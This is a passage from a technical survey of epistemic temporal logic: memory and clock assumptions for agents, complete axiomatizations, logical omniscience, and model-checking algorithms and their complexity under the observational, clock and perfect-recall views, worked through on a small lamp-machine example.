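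Each assumption is necessary. Under clk, the principle fails at $(r_A,1)$ with $\varphi = p$. Agent 1 sees the red lamp and knows that $p$ will still be true at the next step, but one step later it has forgotten the colour and no longer knows $p$. Under apr, the principle fails at $(r_B,0)$ with $\varphi = q$. Agent 1 considers three points possible, and the machine has started one step after each of them. But at $(r_B,1)$ the lamp is still dark, and although agent 1 has forgotten nothing, it has no clock to tell it that a step has passed, so it does not know $q$.

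Asynchronous perfect recall guarantees the weaker property $K_i G\varphi \rightarrow G K_i\varphi$. If an agent knows that $\varphi$ will be true from now on, it will go on knowing $\varphi$.

The converse of the synchronous principle is

$$X K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i X\varphi.$$

Halpern and Vardi used the name "no learning" for the following property: if an agent will know $\varphi$ at the next step, it already knows that $\varphi$ will be true then. Such an agent never finds out anything it could not have predicted. The property fails under spr at $(r_A,0)$ with $\varphi = p$, because agent 1 is about to see the lamp turn red but does not know this yet.

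Agent 2 never learns in this sense, because it can never tell the two runs apart. Its knowledge still changes under spr. At time 1 it knows that the machine has started, though it already knew at time 0 that the machine would start.

The general definition of no learning, which also covers agents without a clock, is like that of perfect recall but concerns the future instead of the past. Whenever the agent cannot tell two points apart, it will go through the same sequence of local states from either point onwards, ignoring consecutive repetitions. The notion comes from Ladner and Reif's work on blindfold games, in which a player follows a fixed strategy without seeing what happens. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* finds that no learning makes model checking under spr much easier.

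### Axioms for each kind of agent

In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi address whether these principles are all that is needed. They consider the 16 combinations of four properties that a system may have (synchrony, perfect recall, no learning and a unique initial state), each with three languages: one agent, several agents, and several agents with common knowledge. For each of the resulting 48 logics of linear time, they either give a complete set of axioms or show that there cannot be one.

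The starting point is S5 for each agent together with the usual axioms for $X$ and $U$. For several agents without common knowledge, and with no assumption about initial states, the following additions make the axioms complete:

| Property of the system | Additional axiom |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| synchrony | none |
| synchrony and perfect recall | $K_i X\varphi \rightarrow X K_i\varphi$ |
| synchrony and no learning | $X K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i X\varphi$ |
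| synchrony, perfect recall and no learning | both of the above |
| no learning | $(K_i\varphi\; U\; K_i\psi) \rightarrow K_i(K_i\varphi\; U\; K_i\psi)$ |
| perfect recall | a longer axiom, given below |

Synchrony alone adds nothing because the language cannot express the time. An agent with a clock knows that it is time 3, but no formula with only $X$ and $U$ means "it is time 3".

Perfect recall without synchrony was the hard case. An early draft of Fagin and colleagues' textbook conjectured that $K_i G\varphi \rightarrow G K_i\varphi$ would be enough. van der Meyden (1994), in *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall*, refuted the conjecture and gave a complete set of axioms. In its later form, the axiom is

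$$K_i\varphi_1 \wedge X(K_i\varphi_2 \wedge \neg K_i\varphi_3) \;\rightarrow\; \neg K_i \neg \big(K_i\varphi_1\; U\; (K_i\varphi_2\; U\; \neg\varphi_3)\big).$$

Suppose that an agent knows $\varphi_1$ now, and that at the next step it will know $\varphi_2$ but not $\varphi_3$. It will then consider possible some point $(r',m')$ at which $\varphi_3$ is false. Because the agent has perfect recall, it must have gone through the same local states on the way to $(r',m')$. So the run $r'$ contains a stretch in which the agent has its present local state and knows $\varphi_1$, followed by a stretch, lasting until $(r',m')$, in which it has its next local state and knows $\varphi_2$. The agent cannot rule out such a run now, as the right-hand side of the axiom expresses. The axiom is complicated because local states can repeat, and an agent without a clock cannot tell how long each stretch lasts.

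A unique initial state usually makes no difference to the axioms, but combined with synchrony and no learning, it means that all agents know exactly the same things at all times. This is because no agent can distinguish any runs at time 0, and none ever learns to do so.

If agents may both forget and learn, there is still a complete set of axioms after common knowledge is added. The additions are the axiom $C_G\varphi \rightarrow E_G(\varphi \wedge C_G\varphi)$ and an induction rule, by which $\varphi \rightarrow C_G\psi$ is provable if $\varphi \rightarrow E_G(\psi \wedge \varphi)$ is. But for two or more agents with perfect recall who can learn, no complete set of axioms exists, because the formulas true in all such systems are too complex for any program to list exactly those formulas.

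### Agents that know every consequence

The S5 principles make every agent a perfect logician. Hintikka already identified this problem, now called logical omniscience, in 1962.

The clause for $K_i$ ignores how hard it is to compute what an agent knows, which is a serious defect for some applications. If an eavesdropper observes a number that is the product of two large primes, the prime factors are the same at every point where it has observed that number. The clause therefore counts the eavesdropper as knowing the factors, even if nobody could compute them in a reasonable time. For a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring, a model checker would report that the eavesdropper knows the secret. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention attackers of this kind, and also distributed protocols whose best possible version requires knowledge that agents cannot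 compute in polynomial time unless P = NP.

They compare four ways to weaken the definition:

- The syntactic approach simply lists the formulas that the agent knows in each situation.
- Awareness requires that $\varphi$ be true in every situation the agent considers possible and also that $\varphi$ be on a list of formulas of which the agent is aware.
- Algorithmic knowledge gives the agent an algorithm, and the agent knows $\varphi$ if the algorithm answers "yes" when given $\varphi$.
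- Impossible worlds are situations that violate the laws of logic. If the agent considers some of them possible, even a logical truth can be false in a situation it has not ruled out.

These repairs can weaken the laws of knowledge too much. Without restrictions on the models, each approach can represent an agent that knows exactly the formulas on any finite list. No general law of knowledge then holds, and an agent can know "$p$ and $q$" without knowing $p$. Some laws hold again if the agent must consider at least one logically possible situation possible. In the awareness approach, for instance, the agent then cannot know both $p$ and $\neg p$. Halpern and Pucella conclude that the right approach depends on the application.

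Newer proposals are designed to retain more structure. In the awareness logic of *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), an agent explicitly knows a consequence only if it is aware of all the propositions needed to infer it. This removes logical omniscience but largely keeps the introspection principles.

The simple definition is worth keeping for model checking because it ignores computing power. If a check shows that an attacker does not know a secret, the result holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power.

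### Knowledge ascribed from outside

A related complaint is that designers ascribe this knowledge from outside, to components that may have no representation of it. Halpern and Moses give the extreme case of an agent that has the same local state at all points. This agent observes nothing, yet it knows every fact that is true throughout the system. In the lamp example, it would know that a fault can have occurred only if the machine has started.

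Ascribed knowledge can guide the design of a real agent. Since the truth of $K_i\varphi$ depends only on agent $i$'s local state, a designer can work out in advance which local states make it true and build a test for them into the agent. For example, under synchronous perfect recall (spr), agent 1 knows $p$ exactly when the lamp is red or has been red before, so the test needs only one bit of memory and the agent never has to reason about runs.

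The choice of view also depends on what the designer wants to prove. Halpern and Moses argue that if agents cannot perform a task even with the knowledge from their complete histories, then in general they cannot perform it at all. If a small part of the history is enough, this may suggest an efficient protocol.

Halpern and Moses also consider a much more liberal definition of knowledge, in which one may credit an agent with knowing any set of facts at each point, as long as the facts are true and the set depends only on the agent's history. Such an agent need not know the consequences of what it knows. Their theorem that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge still holds under this definition, so the two generals' problem does not arise from assuming that the generals are perfect logicians.

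### The model as common knowledge

Adding runs to a system, or removing them with a fairness condition, can change what agents know even if the actual run stays the same. Suppose a wiring defect can turn the lamp red without a fault. We then add a third run in which the lamp is dark, red and green in turn, but $p$ is never true. At $(r_A,1)$ agent 1 still sees a red lamp, but it no longer knows that a fault has occurred.

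A fact that holds at every point of the system is common knowledge, because no chain of indistinguishable points leads out of the system. The agents therefore behave as if they all knew the model, knew that the others knew it, and so on. The standard solution of the muddy children puzzle relies on this. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) describes the solution for two children, which starts with the four possible combinations of muddy and clean foreheads and assumes that this model is common knowledge. The father's announcement removes the combination in which both are clean, and the smaller model becomes common knowledge.

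Artemov (2016), in *Knowing the Model*, calls this a hidden assumption of epistemic logic. His example is a coin toss with stakes so high that Ann should not play without insurance. Ann knows that the coin will land heads or tails, but she has never thought about the size of the stakes. The stakes are high in both situations she considers possible, so by the standard definition she knows that they are high. We could add two situations in which the stakes are low, but that would describe a different Ann, who wonders about the stakes and would rush to buy insurance.

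Artemov solves the problem by starting with the larger model of four situations, working out which formulas are true in each, and then keeping only the two that Ann considers possible, without recalculating what she knows. The stakes are high in both remaining situations, but Ann still does not know that they are high. He proves that every description of agents' knowledge in his general sense, which is a set of complete and consistent situations, can be obtained by cutting down a standard model this way.

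How much this matters depends on the agents. If they are components that one designer built to follow a known protocol, the modeller can reasonably treat the protocol as common knowledge among them. If an agent may be unsure which of several protocols the others follow, the modeller can include the runs of all of them and let the initial state determine which is in use. The agent's uncertainty about the model then becomes ordinary uncertainty about the run, although the enlarged model is again common knowledge. This method does not help with an agent like Ann, who has never considered the alternatives.

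## How the model-checking problem is posed

A model checker receives a finite transition model $M$, a view $V$ and a formula $\varphi$. It must decide whether $\varphi$ is true at the start of every run that $M$ generates under $V$. Huang and van der Meyden write this as

$$M \models^V \varphi \quad\text{if}\quad I^V(M),(r,0) \models \varphi \;\text{ for every run } r \in R^V(M).$$

The formula is evaluated only at time 0, so a requirement that should hold at all times needs the operator $G$. Under clk, for example, the lamp model satisfies $K_1 \neg q$, because agent 1 knows at time 0 that the machine has not started, but it does not satisfy $G K_1 \neg q$. Under obs, later times can affect even a formula without temporal operators. There $K_1 \neg q$ fails, because agent 1 cannot tell time 0 from $(r_B,1)$, where the machine has started. Under clk and spr, later times cannot affect such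 a formula, because an agent at time 0 considers only points at time 0 possible. So if $M$ satisfies $\varphi$, it also satisfies $K_i\varphi$ and even $C_G\varphi$.

A "no" answer means that $\varphi$ fails on at least one run, not that $\neg\varphi$ holds on all of them. The lamp model satisfies neither $F p$ nor $\neg F p$, because a fault occurs on one run but not on the other.

### Why the view is part of the question

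The transition model does not determine how much the agents remember, and the same $M$ and $\varphi$ can get different answers under different views. Suppose we require that agent 1 know about a fault whenever one has occurred:

$$G(p \rightarrow K_1 p).$$

There is no fault on $r_B$, so the implication is true at every time. On $r_A$, $p$ is true from time 1 on. The lamp is red only at $(r_A,1)$, so agent 1 knows $p$ there under all four views. Once the lamp is green, agent 1 still remembers the red lamp under spr and apr, so the answer is yes. Under obs and clk, it cannot tell $(r_A,2)$ from $(r_B,2)$, where $p$ is false, so the answer is no.

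A single run is enough to refute an LTL formula, but this refutation needs two. The formula fails on $r_A$, but it would hold if $r_A$ were the only run, because agent 1 would then know $p$ from time 1 on. The counterexample must therefore also include $r_B$, which agent 1 cannot rule out at time 2. Nested knowledge operators can require more runs, which makes counterexamples harder for tools to present.

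The weaker requirement $F p \rightarrow F K_1 p$ may suit the designer better. It requires only that, if a fault ever occurs, agent 1 know about it at some time. The formula holds under all four views, so a component that only has to react once, when the lamp turns red, needs no memory.

The right view depends on the purpose of the check. Engelhardt and colleagues consider perfect recall most appropriate for security and for deriving protocols that make the best use of the available information. The other views are closer to how people build systems. Huang and van der Meyden defend the clock view in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (2011), arguing that many systems have clocks and that protocols use them, for example for timeouts.

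One check sometimes gives the answer for several views, because an agent under spr can tell apart any two points that it can tell apart under another view. If $G \neg K_i s$ holds under spr, meaning that an attacker with synchronous perfect recall never learns a secret $s$, then it also holds under the other three views. If $G(p \rightarrow K_i p)$ holds under obs, it holds under all four.

### Three input languages

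The formulas of CTL\*K have the grammar

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid X\varphi \mid \varphi\, U\, \varphi \mid A\varphi \mid K_i\varphi,$$

where $p$ is any atomic fact and $i$ any agent. The other operators are abbreviations, with $E\varphi$ short for $\neg A \neg\varphi$. Knowledge operators may appear both inside and outside temporal ones. LTLK and CTLK are fragments of this language, and each of the three has a larger version with $C_G$.

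| Language | Restriction | Example | Holds in the lamp model under |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLK | no $A$ or $E$ | $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ | spr, apr |
| CTLK | $A$ or $E$ directly before each temporal operator | $AG(\neg q \rightarrow EF\, K_1 p)$ | all four views |
| CTL\*K | none | $E\, GF\, K_1 p$ | spr, apr |

The CTLK example means that, as long as the machine has not started, agent 1 may still come to know of a fault. The CTL\*K example means that, on some run, agent 1 knows of a fault infinitely often.

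The quantifiers $A$ and $E$ range over the runs that share the current run's history. $A\varphi$ is true at $(r,m)$ if $\varphi$ is true at $(r',m)$ for every run $r'$ with $r'(k) = r(k)$ for $k = 0, \dots, m$. The formula $E F p$ is true at $(r_B,0)$ even though no fault occurs on $r_B$, because $r_A$ starts in the same state. The two histories have diverged by $(r_B,1)$, and $E F p$ is false there.

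In ordinary CTL it would be enough for $r'$ to be in the same model state as $r$ at time $m$, because what can happen next depends only on that state. But an agent's memory also depends on how the system got there. Suppose the lamp machine can also have a silent fault, which leaves the lamp dark at time 1. We add a state $d_1$ for this fault, with $p$ and $q$ true and a transition to $a_2$, and call the new run $r_C$. At time 2, both $r_A$ and $r_C$ are in state $a_2$. Under spr, agent 1 remembers a red lamp on $r_A$ and knows $p$. On $r_C$ it has seen the same things as on $r_B$, so it does not know $p$. If $A$ ranged over both runs, $A K_1 p$ would be false at $(r_A,2)$, even though agent 1 remembers the red lamp in every possible continuation of $r_A$. In Huang and van der Meyden's algorithms, the test for $A$ therefore compares entire histories under spr, but only current states under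 clk.

An agent's local state depends only on the history so far, so the agent cannot tell apart two runs that share that history. Hence $K_i\varphi \rightarrow A\varphi$ is always true: an agent can know that something will happen only if it happens on every possible continuation. So $K_i\varphi$ and $K_i A\varphi$ are equivalent. This equivalence reconciles the grammar above with the one in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, where LTLK formulas have a path quantifier directly after each knowledge operator.

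### Initial states and fairness

Some papers allow a set of initial states, while others, including Lomuscio and Penczek's survey, allow only one. If there are several, agents may not know which one the system started in. A model with several initial states can be converted to one with a single initial state by adding an artificial state that leads to all the original ones. This preserves the agents' uncertainty, provided that the new state has an observation of its own.

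Suppose we describe the lamp machine only from the moment after it starts, with initial states $a_1$ and $b_1$. Then $q$ is true at every point and agent 1 always knows it. If we add $s_0$ as the artificial initial state and leave its lamp dark, agent 1 under obs cannot tell $s_0$ from $b_1$, so at $b_1$ it no longer knows $q$. Giving $s_0$ a new observation, such as "off", removes the problem. Under clk and spr, the clock already distinguishes the new point from the others.

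*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* also gives a version for one particular starting state $s$. Each state gets a fact $p_s$ that is true only there, and the formula to check becomes $AX(p_s \rightarrow \varphi)$ instead of $AX\varphi$. The system then starts in $s$, but the agents do not necessarily know this.

Fairness conditions are similarly a convenience in LTLK. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* how to move such a condition into the formula. They mark the states that a run must visit infinitely often with a new fact, $\mathit{acc}$, which no agent observes, and let $\mathit{Fair}$ stand for $GF\,\mathit{acc}$. They then replace every subformula $K_i\psi$ by $K_i(\mathit{Fair} \rightarrow \psi)$, and the resulting formula $\varphi'$ by $\mathit{Fair} \rightarrow \varphi'$. The replacement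 inside the knowledge operators is necessary because the agents must also disregard unfair runs.

### Models written as programs

How we write down the model makes a much greater difference. An explicit model lists every state and transition. A succinct model describes them by formulas over Boolean variables. For the lamp machine, three variables are enough: $p$, $q$ and $g$ for "the lamp is green". All three are false initially, and with primes marking the values at the next step, the transition relation is

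$$q' \;\wedge\; (q \rightarrow (p' \leftrightarrow p)) \;\wedge\; (g' \leftrightarrow q).$$

After the first step, the machine has started. A fault may or may not be present at that step, and this does not change afterwards. The lamp is green whenever the machine had already started one step earlier. Agent 2 observes $g$, while agent 1 observes both $g$ and $p \wedge \neg g$, which is true when the lamp is red. The machine can reach five of the eight truth assignments, and these are the five states of the original model.

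Such a description saves little here, but larger systems suffer from state explosion, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states may take exponential time in the length of the program. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) warn that results for explicit models can substantially underestimate how hard the problem is for practical tools, because the input languages of tools such as MCMAS and MCK translate naturally into succinct models. Most complexity results for knowledge and time nevertheless assume an explicit model.

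### Three measures of complexity

Huang and van der Meyden distinguish three ways to measure the difficulty of the problem for a given view:

- Combined complexity treats both the model and the formula as input.
- Model complexity fixes the formula and measures how the difficulty grows with the model.
- Formula complexity fixes the model and measures how the difficulty grows with the formula.

Combined complexity does not always distinguish a usable method from an unusable one. Suppose one algorithm takes $|M| \cdot 2^{|\varphi|}$ steps and another takes $|\varphi| \cdot 2^{|M|}$. Both are exponential in the size of the combined input. For a formula of size 10 and a model with a million states, the first needs about a billion steps, which a computer can perform in seconds, while the second needs a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits.

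Real inputs tend to pair a short formula with a large model, so model complexity, which is measured with the formula fixed, is usually the best guide to what is feasible. Engelhardt and colleagues show that adding knowledge operators to LTL can raise the model complexity without changing the combined complexity. For agents with perfect recall, researchers also use an intermediate measure that limits the formula's alternation depth but lets its length and the model vary.

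### How the problem differs from satisfiability

Before anyone studied model checking for knowledge and time, Halpern and Vardi had classified the complexity of satisfiability and validity for 96 logics. A formula is satisfiable in a class of interpreted systems if it is true at some point of some system in the class, and valid if it is true at every point of every system in the class. Of the 96 logics, 48 are linear-time logics whose axioms Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi later studied. The other 48 are their branching-time counterparts.

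A model checker evaluates a formula in one given system, whereas a satisfiability algorithm must determine whether any of infinitely many candidate systems satisfies it. The formula $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ is satisfiable, for example by any system in which $p$ is never true, but this doesn't show whether it holds for the lamp. Validity is more useful to someone checking a model, because a valid formula doesn't need to be checked. For example, $K_i X\varphi \rightarrow X K_i\varphi$ is valid for synchronous perfect recall (spr), so every model satisfies it under spr.

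The same assumption can have opposite effects on deciding validity and on model checking. With several agents, linear time and no common knowledge, deciding validity is in PSPACE if no further assumptions are made. It becomes non-elementary if agents are assumed not to learn, according to the results summarised in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* points out that model checking can only become easier under such an assumption, because the algorithm has fewer models to deal with.

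Model checking can be decidable even when satisfiability for the same language is not. Dima, in *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008), proves that no algorithm decides satisfiability for CTLK under synchronous perfect recall, even without common knowledge, but gives an algorithm for model checking the same language.

### What a "yes" establishes

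A "yes" means that the formula holds in $M$ under the chosen view. Whether it also holds in the real system depends on how well $M$ describes that system, and this dependence is more delicate for formulas about knowledge than for LTL formulas.

If an LTL formula holds in a model that includes every real run, it also holds in the real system, even if the model includes runs that could never happen. Engineers can therefore safely leave details open and let the model allow too many runs. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) calls such a model a "gray box" and warns that a verdict based on it can mislead, since some of its executions may be impossible in reality.

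When a formula contains knowledge operators, including an impossible run in the model can change the answer from "no" to "yes". The lamp model satisfies $G \neg K_2 p$ under all four views, so agent 2 never finds out about a fault, but only because it cannot rule out $r_B$. If the real machine always develops a fault, and agent 2 knows how the machine works, then agent 2 knows $p$ as soon as the fault has occurred and it can tell that the machine has started. A secrecy result therefore applies to the real system only if the runs that keep the agent uncertain can really occur.

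Missing runs can make the opposite kind of requirement, that an agent knows something, appear to hold when it does not. The lamp model satisfies $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ under spr. Once we add the silent fault, the formula fails at $(r_C,1)$, because agent 1 sees a dark lamp and cannot exclude $r_B$. A designer who forgot about silent faults would wrongly conclude that agent 1 always notices a fault.

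The real agent must also have the memory that the view assumes. A "yes" under spr shows that agent 1's observations contain enough information to detect every fault. The obs view describes a component that stores none of these observations, and the answer under obs is "no".

Finally, a formula can hold simply because the system has no runs. If we impose the two fairness sets $\{a_2\}$ and $\{b_2\}$ together on the lamp model, no path visits both infinitely often, so the system has no runs and every formula holds in it, including $p \wedge \neg p$. Engelhardt and colleagues exclude such models by requiring that a fair path start from every state.

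## Checking agents without memory, with and without a clock

Under the observational view (obs), the finite set of model states can replace the infinite set of points, so the standard CTL model-checking algorithm needs only an extra step for knowledge.

### Labelling the states

The algorithm takes the subformulas of $\varphi$ in order of length, shortest first. For each subformula $\psi$ it computes the set $S_\psi$ of states where $\psi$ is true. It has always dealt with the parts of a formula before it reaches the formula itself, so each step handles a single operator. Without fairness conditions, the steps for CTL are:

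- **Facts and connectives:** The labelling $\pi$ gives the set for an atomic fact. Negation takes the complement of a set, and conjunction the intersection of two.
- **$EX\,\psi$:** Take all states that have a successor in $S_\psi$.
- **$E(\psi\,U\,\chi)$:** Start with $S_\chi$. Keep adding states of $S_\psi$ that have a successor in the set, until nothing changes.
- **$EG\,\psi$:** Start with $S_\psi$. Keep removing states that have no successor left in the set, until nothing changes.

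The other CTL operators are abbreviations. With fairness conditions, $EX$ and $E(\psi\,U\,\chi)$ count only states from which a fair path starts, and $EG$ needs a loop that visits every fairness set. The answer is "yes" if $S_\varphi$ contains all initial states from which a fair path starts. Tools store these sets as decision diagrams instead of listing the states.

For knowledge, let $S_{\mathrm{reach}}$ be the set of states that some path from an initial state leads to, and $S_{\mathrm{fair}}$ the set of states from which some fair path starts. Then

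$$S_{K_i\psi} = \{\, s \in S \;\mid\; s' \in S_\psi \text{ for all } s' \in S_{\mathrm{fair}} \cap S_{\mathrm{reach}} \text{ with } O_i(s') = O_i(s) \,\}.$$

The restriction on $s'$ is there because, as Huang and van der Meyden note, a state occurs in some run exactly when it is both fair and reachable. If it is both, we can join a path that leads to it with a fair path that starts from it. The joined path is fair because fairness depends only on which states a path visits infinitely often.

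For the formula $AG(\neg q \rightarrow EF\,K_1 p)$, the algorithm labels the lamp model as follows:

| Subformula | True in |
|---|---|
| $p$ | $a_1$, $a_2$ |
| $K_1 p$ | $a_1$ |
| $EF\,K_1 p$ | $s_0$, $a_1$ |
| $\neg q \rightarrow EF\,K_1 p$ | all states |
| $AG(\neg q \rightarrow EF\,K_1 p)$ | all states |

An ordinary CTL model checker can safely label unreachable states too, because nothing at a reachable state depends on them. This no longer holds once formulas include knowledge. For example, the version of the lamp machine with three Boolean variables $p$, $q$ and $g$ has eight truth assignments, five of them reachable. In the three unreachable ones, the machine has not started ($q$ is false), but the lamp is red in one ($p$ true, $g$ false) and green in the other two. Agent 1 should know that the machine has started whenever the lamp is red or green. If the step for $K_1$ also ranges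 over the unreachable assignments, however, every colour of the lamp becomes compatible with $\neg q$, and the algorithm labels no state with $K_1 q$. It then wrongly reports that $AG\,\neg K_1 q$ holds, meaning that agent 1 never finds out that the machine has started.

A reachable state that is not fair, such as $b_1$ under the fairness set $\{a_2\}$, causes the same kind of error.

### Common knowledge as a fixpoint

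For $C_G\psi$, write $Z$ for $S_{\mathrm{fair}} \cap S_{\mathrm{reach}}$ and compute a shrinking sequence of sets:

$$\begin{aligned}
U_0 &= Z \\
U_{j+1} &= \{\, s \in Z \mid s' \in S_\psi \cap U_j \text{ for all } i \in G \text{ and } s' \in Z \text{ with } O_i(s') = O_i(s) \,\}
\end{aligned}$$

The set $U_j$ contains the states from which no chain of at most $j$ steps between indistinguishable states leads to a state where $\psi$ is false. The sequence stops changing after at most $|S|$ rounds, and the last set contains the states of $Z$ at which $\psi$ is common knowledge.

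In the lamp model, take $q$ and the group of both agents. $U_1$ is $\{a_2, b_2\}$ because agent 1 cannot tell $b_1$ from $s_0$, and agent 2 cannot tell $a_1$ from $s_0$. $U_2$ is the same set, so the computation stops. Under obs, the fact that the machine has started is common knowledge exactly when the lamp is green.

### Why knowledge costs nothing extra under obs

The step for $K_i\psi$ takes two passes over the states. The first pass finds the observations that agent $i$ can make in some fair and reachable state where $\psi$ is false, and the second labels every state where the agent's observation is not one of these. This is no more work than a temporal operator needs, so CTLK model checking is PTIME-complete, like CTL model checking, even with common knowledge.

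LTLK needs one more idea, because a state does not determine whether a formula such as $F p$ is true. In the lamp model, $F p$ is true at $(r_A,0)$ and false at $(r_B,0)$, though both points are in state $s_0$. But the truth of $K_i\psi$ does depend only on the state. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore replace each knowledge subformula by a new atomic fact, starting with the innermost ones:

1. For each fair and reachable state $t$, run an ordinary LTL model checker to find out whether $\psi$ holds on all fair paths from $t$.
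2. Attach a new fact $k$ to each state $s$ for which all fair and reachable states with the same observation for agent $i$ have passed this test.
3. Replace $K_i\psi$ by $k$ in the larger formula and continue outwards.

The fact $k$ that replaces $K_1 p$ in $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$ is true only in $a_1$. The LTL model checker rejects $G(p \rightarrow k)$ because $p$ is true and $k$ is false in $a_2$.

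The new facts take one bit for each state and knowledge subformula, and each LTL check takes polynomial memory, so the procedure stays in PSPACE. LTL alone is PSPACE-hard, so no better bound is possible for LTLK. The same method works for CTL\*K, because the truth of $A\psi$ under obs also depends only on the state. Engelhardt and colleagues published the result for LTLK with common knowledge in 2007. They had not found it stated earlier, but they mention closely related work by Vardi on knowledge-based programs.

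These bounds assume that the input lists the model's states. If the model is given as a program, model checking is PSPACE-complete even for plain CTL, and *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications*, by Lomuscio and Raimondi, shows that the same is true for CTLK. So adding knowledge under obs doesn't raise the complexity class here either.

### With a clock, knowledge depends on a set of states

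Under the clock view (clk), an agent at time $m$ considers possible only states that can occur at time $m$. Let $P_m$ be the set of these states. Then $P_0 = I$, and $P_{m+1}$ contains all successors of states in $P_m$. (To keep the definitions short, suppose that a fair path starts from every state. Otherwise, delete the states from which none does.)

The agent can now know different things in the same model state at different times. Huang and van der Meyden give a model with three states, here called $u$, $v$ and $w$. The system starts in $u$ or $v$. From $u$ it can only stay in $u$, and from $v$ it alternates between $w$ and $v$ forever, so $P_m$ is $\{u,v\}$ at even times and $\{u,w\}$ at odd times. The agent cannot tell $u$ from $v$, and $p$ is true only in $v$. On the run that stays in $u$, the agent therefore knows $\neg p$ at odd times but not at even ones.

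Huang and van der Meyden use this model to show that an earlier algorithm by Luo, Su and colleagues is incorrect. To disprove $AF\,K\neg p$, that algorithm looks for a loop on which the agent never knows $\neg p$. Here it finds the loop from $u$ to $u$, confirms that $v$ can occur at the same time as $u$, and reports a counterexample. But it confirms this only for time 0. At time 1 the system cannot be in $v$, so the agent knows $\neg p$ and the formula holds.

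The remedy is to make the set $P_m$ part of the state. We build a new transition model from $M$ as follows:

- Its states are pairs $(s,P)$ with $s \in P \subseteq S$.
- Its initial states are the pairs $(s,I)$ with $s \in I$.
- $(s,P) \rightarrow (t,Q)$ if $s \rightarrow t$ and $Q$ is the set of all successors of states in $P$.
- In $(s,P)$, agent $i$ observes both $O_i(s)$ and $P$.
- The facts true in $(s,P)$ are those true in $s$.

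$M$ satisfies a formula under clk exactly when this product satisfies it under obs. In the product, the agents observe the set $P_m$ instead of the time. The same things can happen after any two times with the same set, so this replacement doesn't change which formulas hold.

For the lamp machine, the sets are $\{s_0\}$ at time 0, $\{a_1,b_1\}$ at time 1 and $\{a_2,b_2\}$ from time 2 on. The reachable part of the product has five pairs:

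| Pair | Agent 1 cannot tell it from | $K_1 q$ | $K_1 p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(s_0, \{s_0\})$ | no other pair | false | false |
| $(a_1, \{a_1,b_1\})$ | no other pair | true | true |
| $(b_1, \{a_1,b_1\})$ | no other pair | true | false |
| $(a_2, \{a_2,b_2\})$ | $(b_2, \{a_2,b_2\})$ | true | false |
| $(b_2, \{a_2,b_2\})$ | $(a_2, \{a_2,b_2\})$ | true | false |

The sets replace the clock. $s_0$ and $b_1$ have the same observation but different sets, while $a_2$ and $b_2$ have the same observation and the same set.

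The product does not need the filter for reachable states. If $(s,P)$ is reachable, then $P$ is the set $P_m$ for some time $m$, so any pair $(t,P)$ with $t \in P$ is reachable too. An agent in a reachable pair therefore never considers an unreachable pair possible. Omitting the filter is useful because the product can be far too large to search in advance.

There are $2^{|S|}$ subsets of $S$, and even in a simple model the sets $P_m$ can include very many of them. Suppose a model consists of five separate cycles of lengths 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, each with one initial state. It has 28 states, but the sets $P_m$ repeat only after $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdot 7 \cdot 11 = 2310$ steps. Adding a sixth cycle, of length 13, increases the number of states to 41 and the number of sets to 30,030.

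The algorithm of Engelhardt and colleagues generates pairs as it needs them instead of storing the whole product. A single pair takes little more than $|S|$ bits. To refute an LTLK formula, the algorithm must find a path to a loop in the product, and both may be exponentially long. It finds them by repeated halving. To test whether a path of at most $2^N$ steps leads from one pair to another, it guesses the pair in the middle and tests each half the same way, so it needs to store only about $N$ pairs at a time. At each pair it also guesses which knowledge subformulas are true, and checks these guesses by calling itself on the smaller formulas. The search uses polynomial memory, so LTLK with common knowledge is PSPACE-complete under clk as well.

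### Replacing path quantifiers by an extra agent

Huang and van der Meyden extend this result to CTL\*K by translating path quantifiers into knowledge. They add an agent, $\top$, that sees the whole state, so that $O_\top(s) = s$ for every $s$. They then replace each $A$ by $K_\top$ and each $E$ by $\neg K_\top \neg$. The formula $AG(\neg q \rightarrow EF\,K_1 p)$, for example, becomes

$$K_\top G(\neg q \rightarrow \neg K_\top \neg F K_1 p),$$

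which belongs to LTLK.

This needs a proof because, at $(r,m)$, the quantifier $A$ ranges over the runs that share the whole history of $r$, while $K_\top$ ranges over all runs that are in the same state at time $m$, whatever their history. Suppose that $A\varphi$ is true at $(r,m)$, and let $r'$ be any run with $r'(m) = r(m)$. Let $r''$ be the run that follows $r$ until time $m$ and $r'$ afterwards. It shares the history of $r$, so $\varphi$ is true at $(r'',m)$. From time $m$ on, $r''$ and $r'$ go through the same states at the same times. The formula $\varphi$ has no operators for the past, and agents under clk don't remember it, so $\varphi$ must be true at $(r',m)$ too. Hence $K_\top\varphi$ is true at $(r,m)$. The converse holds because $K_\top$ ranges over every run that $A$ does.

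The translation adds one agent and hardly changes the length of the formula. CTL\*K is therefore in PSPACE under clk, and since it contains LTL, it is PSPACE-complete.

### What the clock costs

With a clock, the combined complexity is still that of LTL, but the model complexity is higher. Engelhardt and colleagues show that for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, there is a fixed LTLK formula whose model-checking problem under clk is hard for that level.

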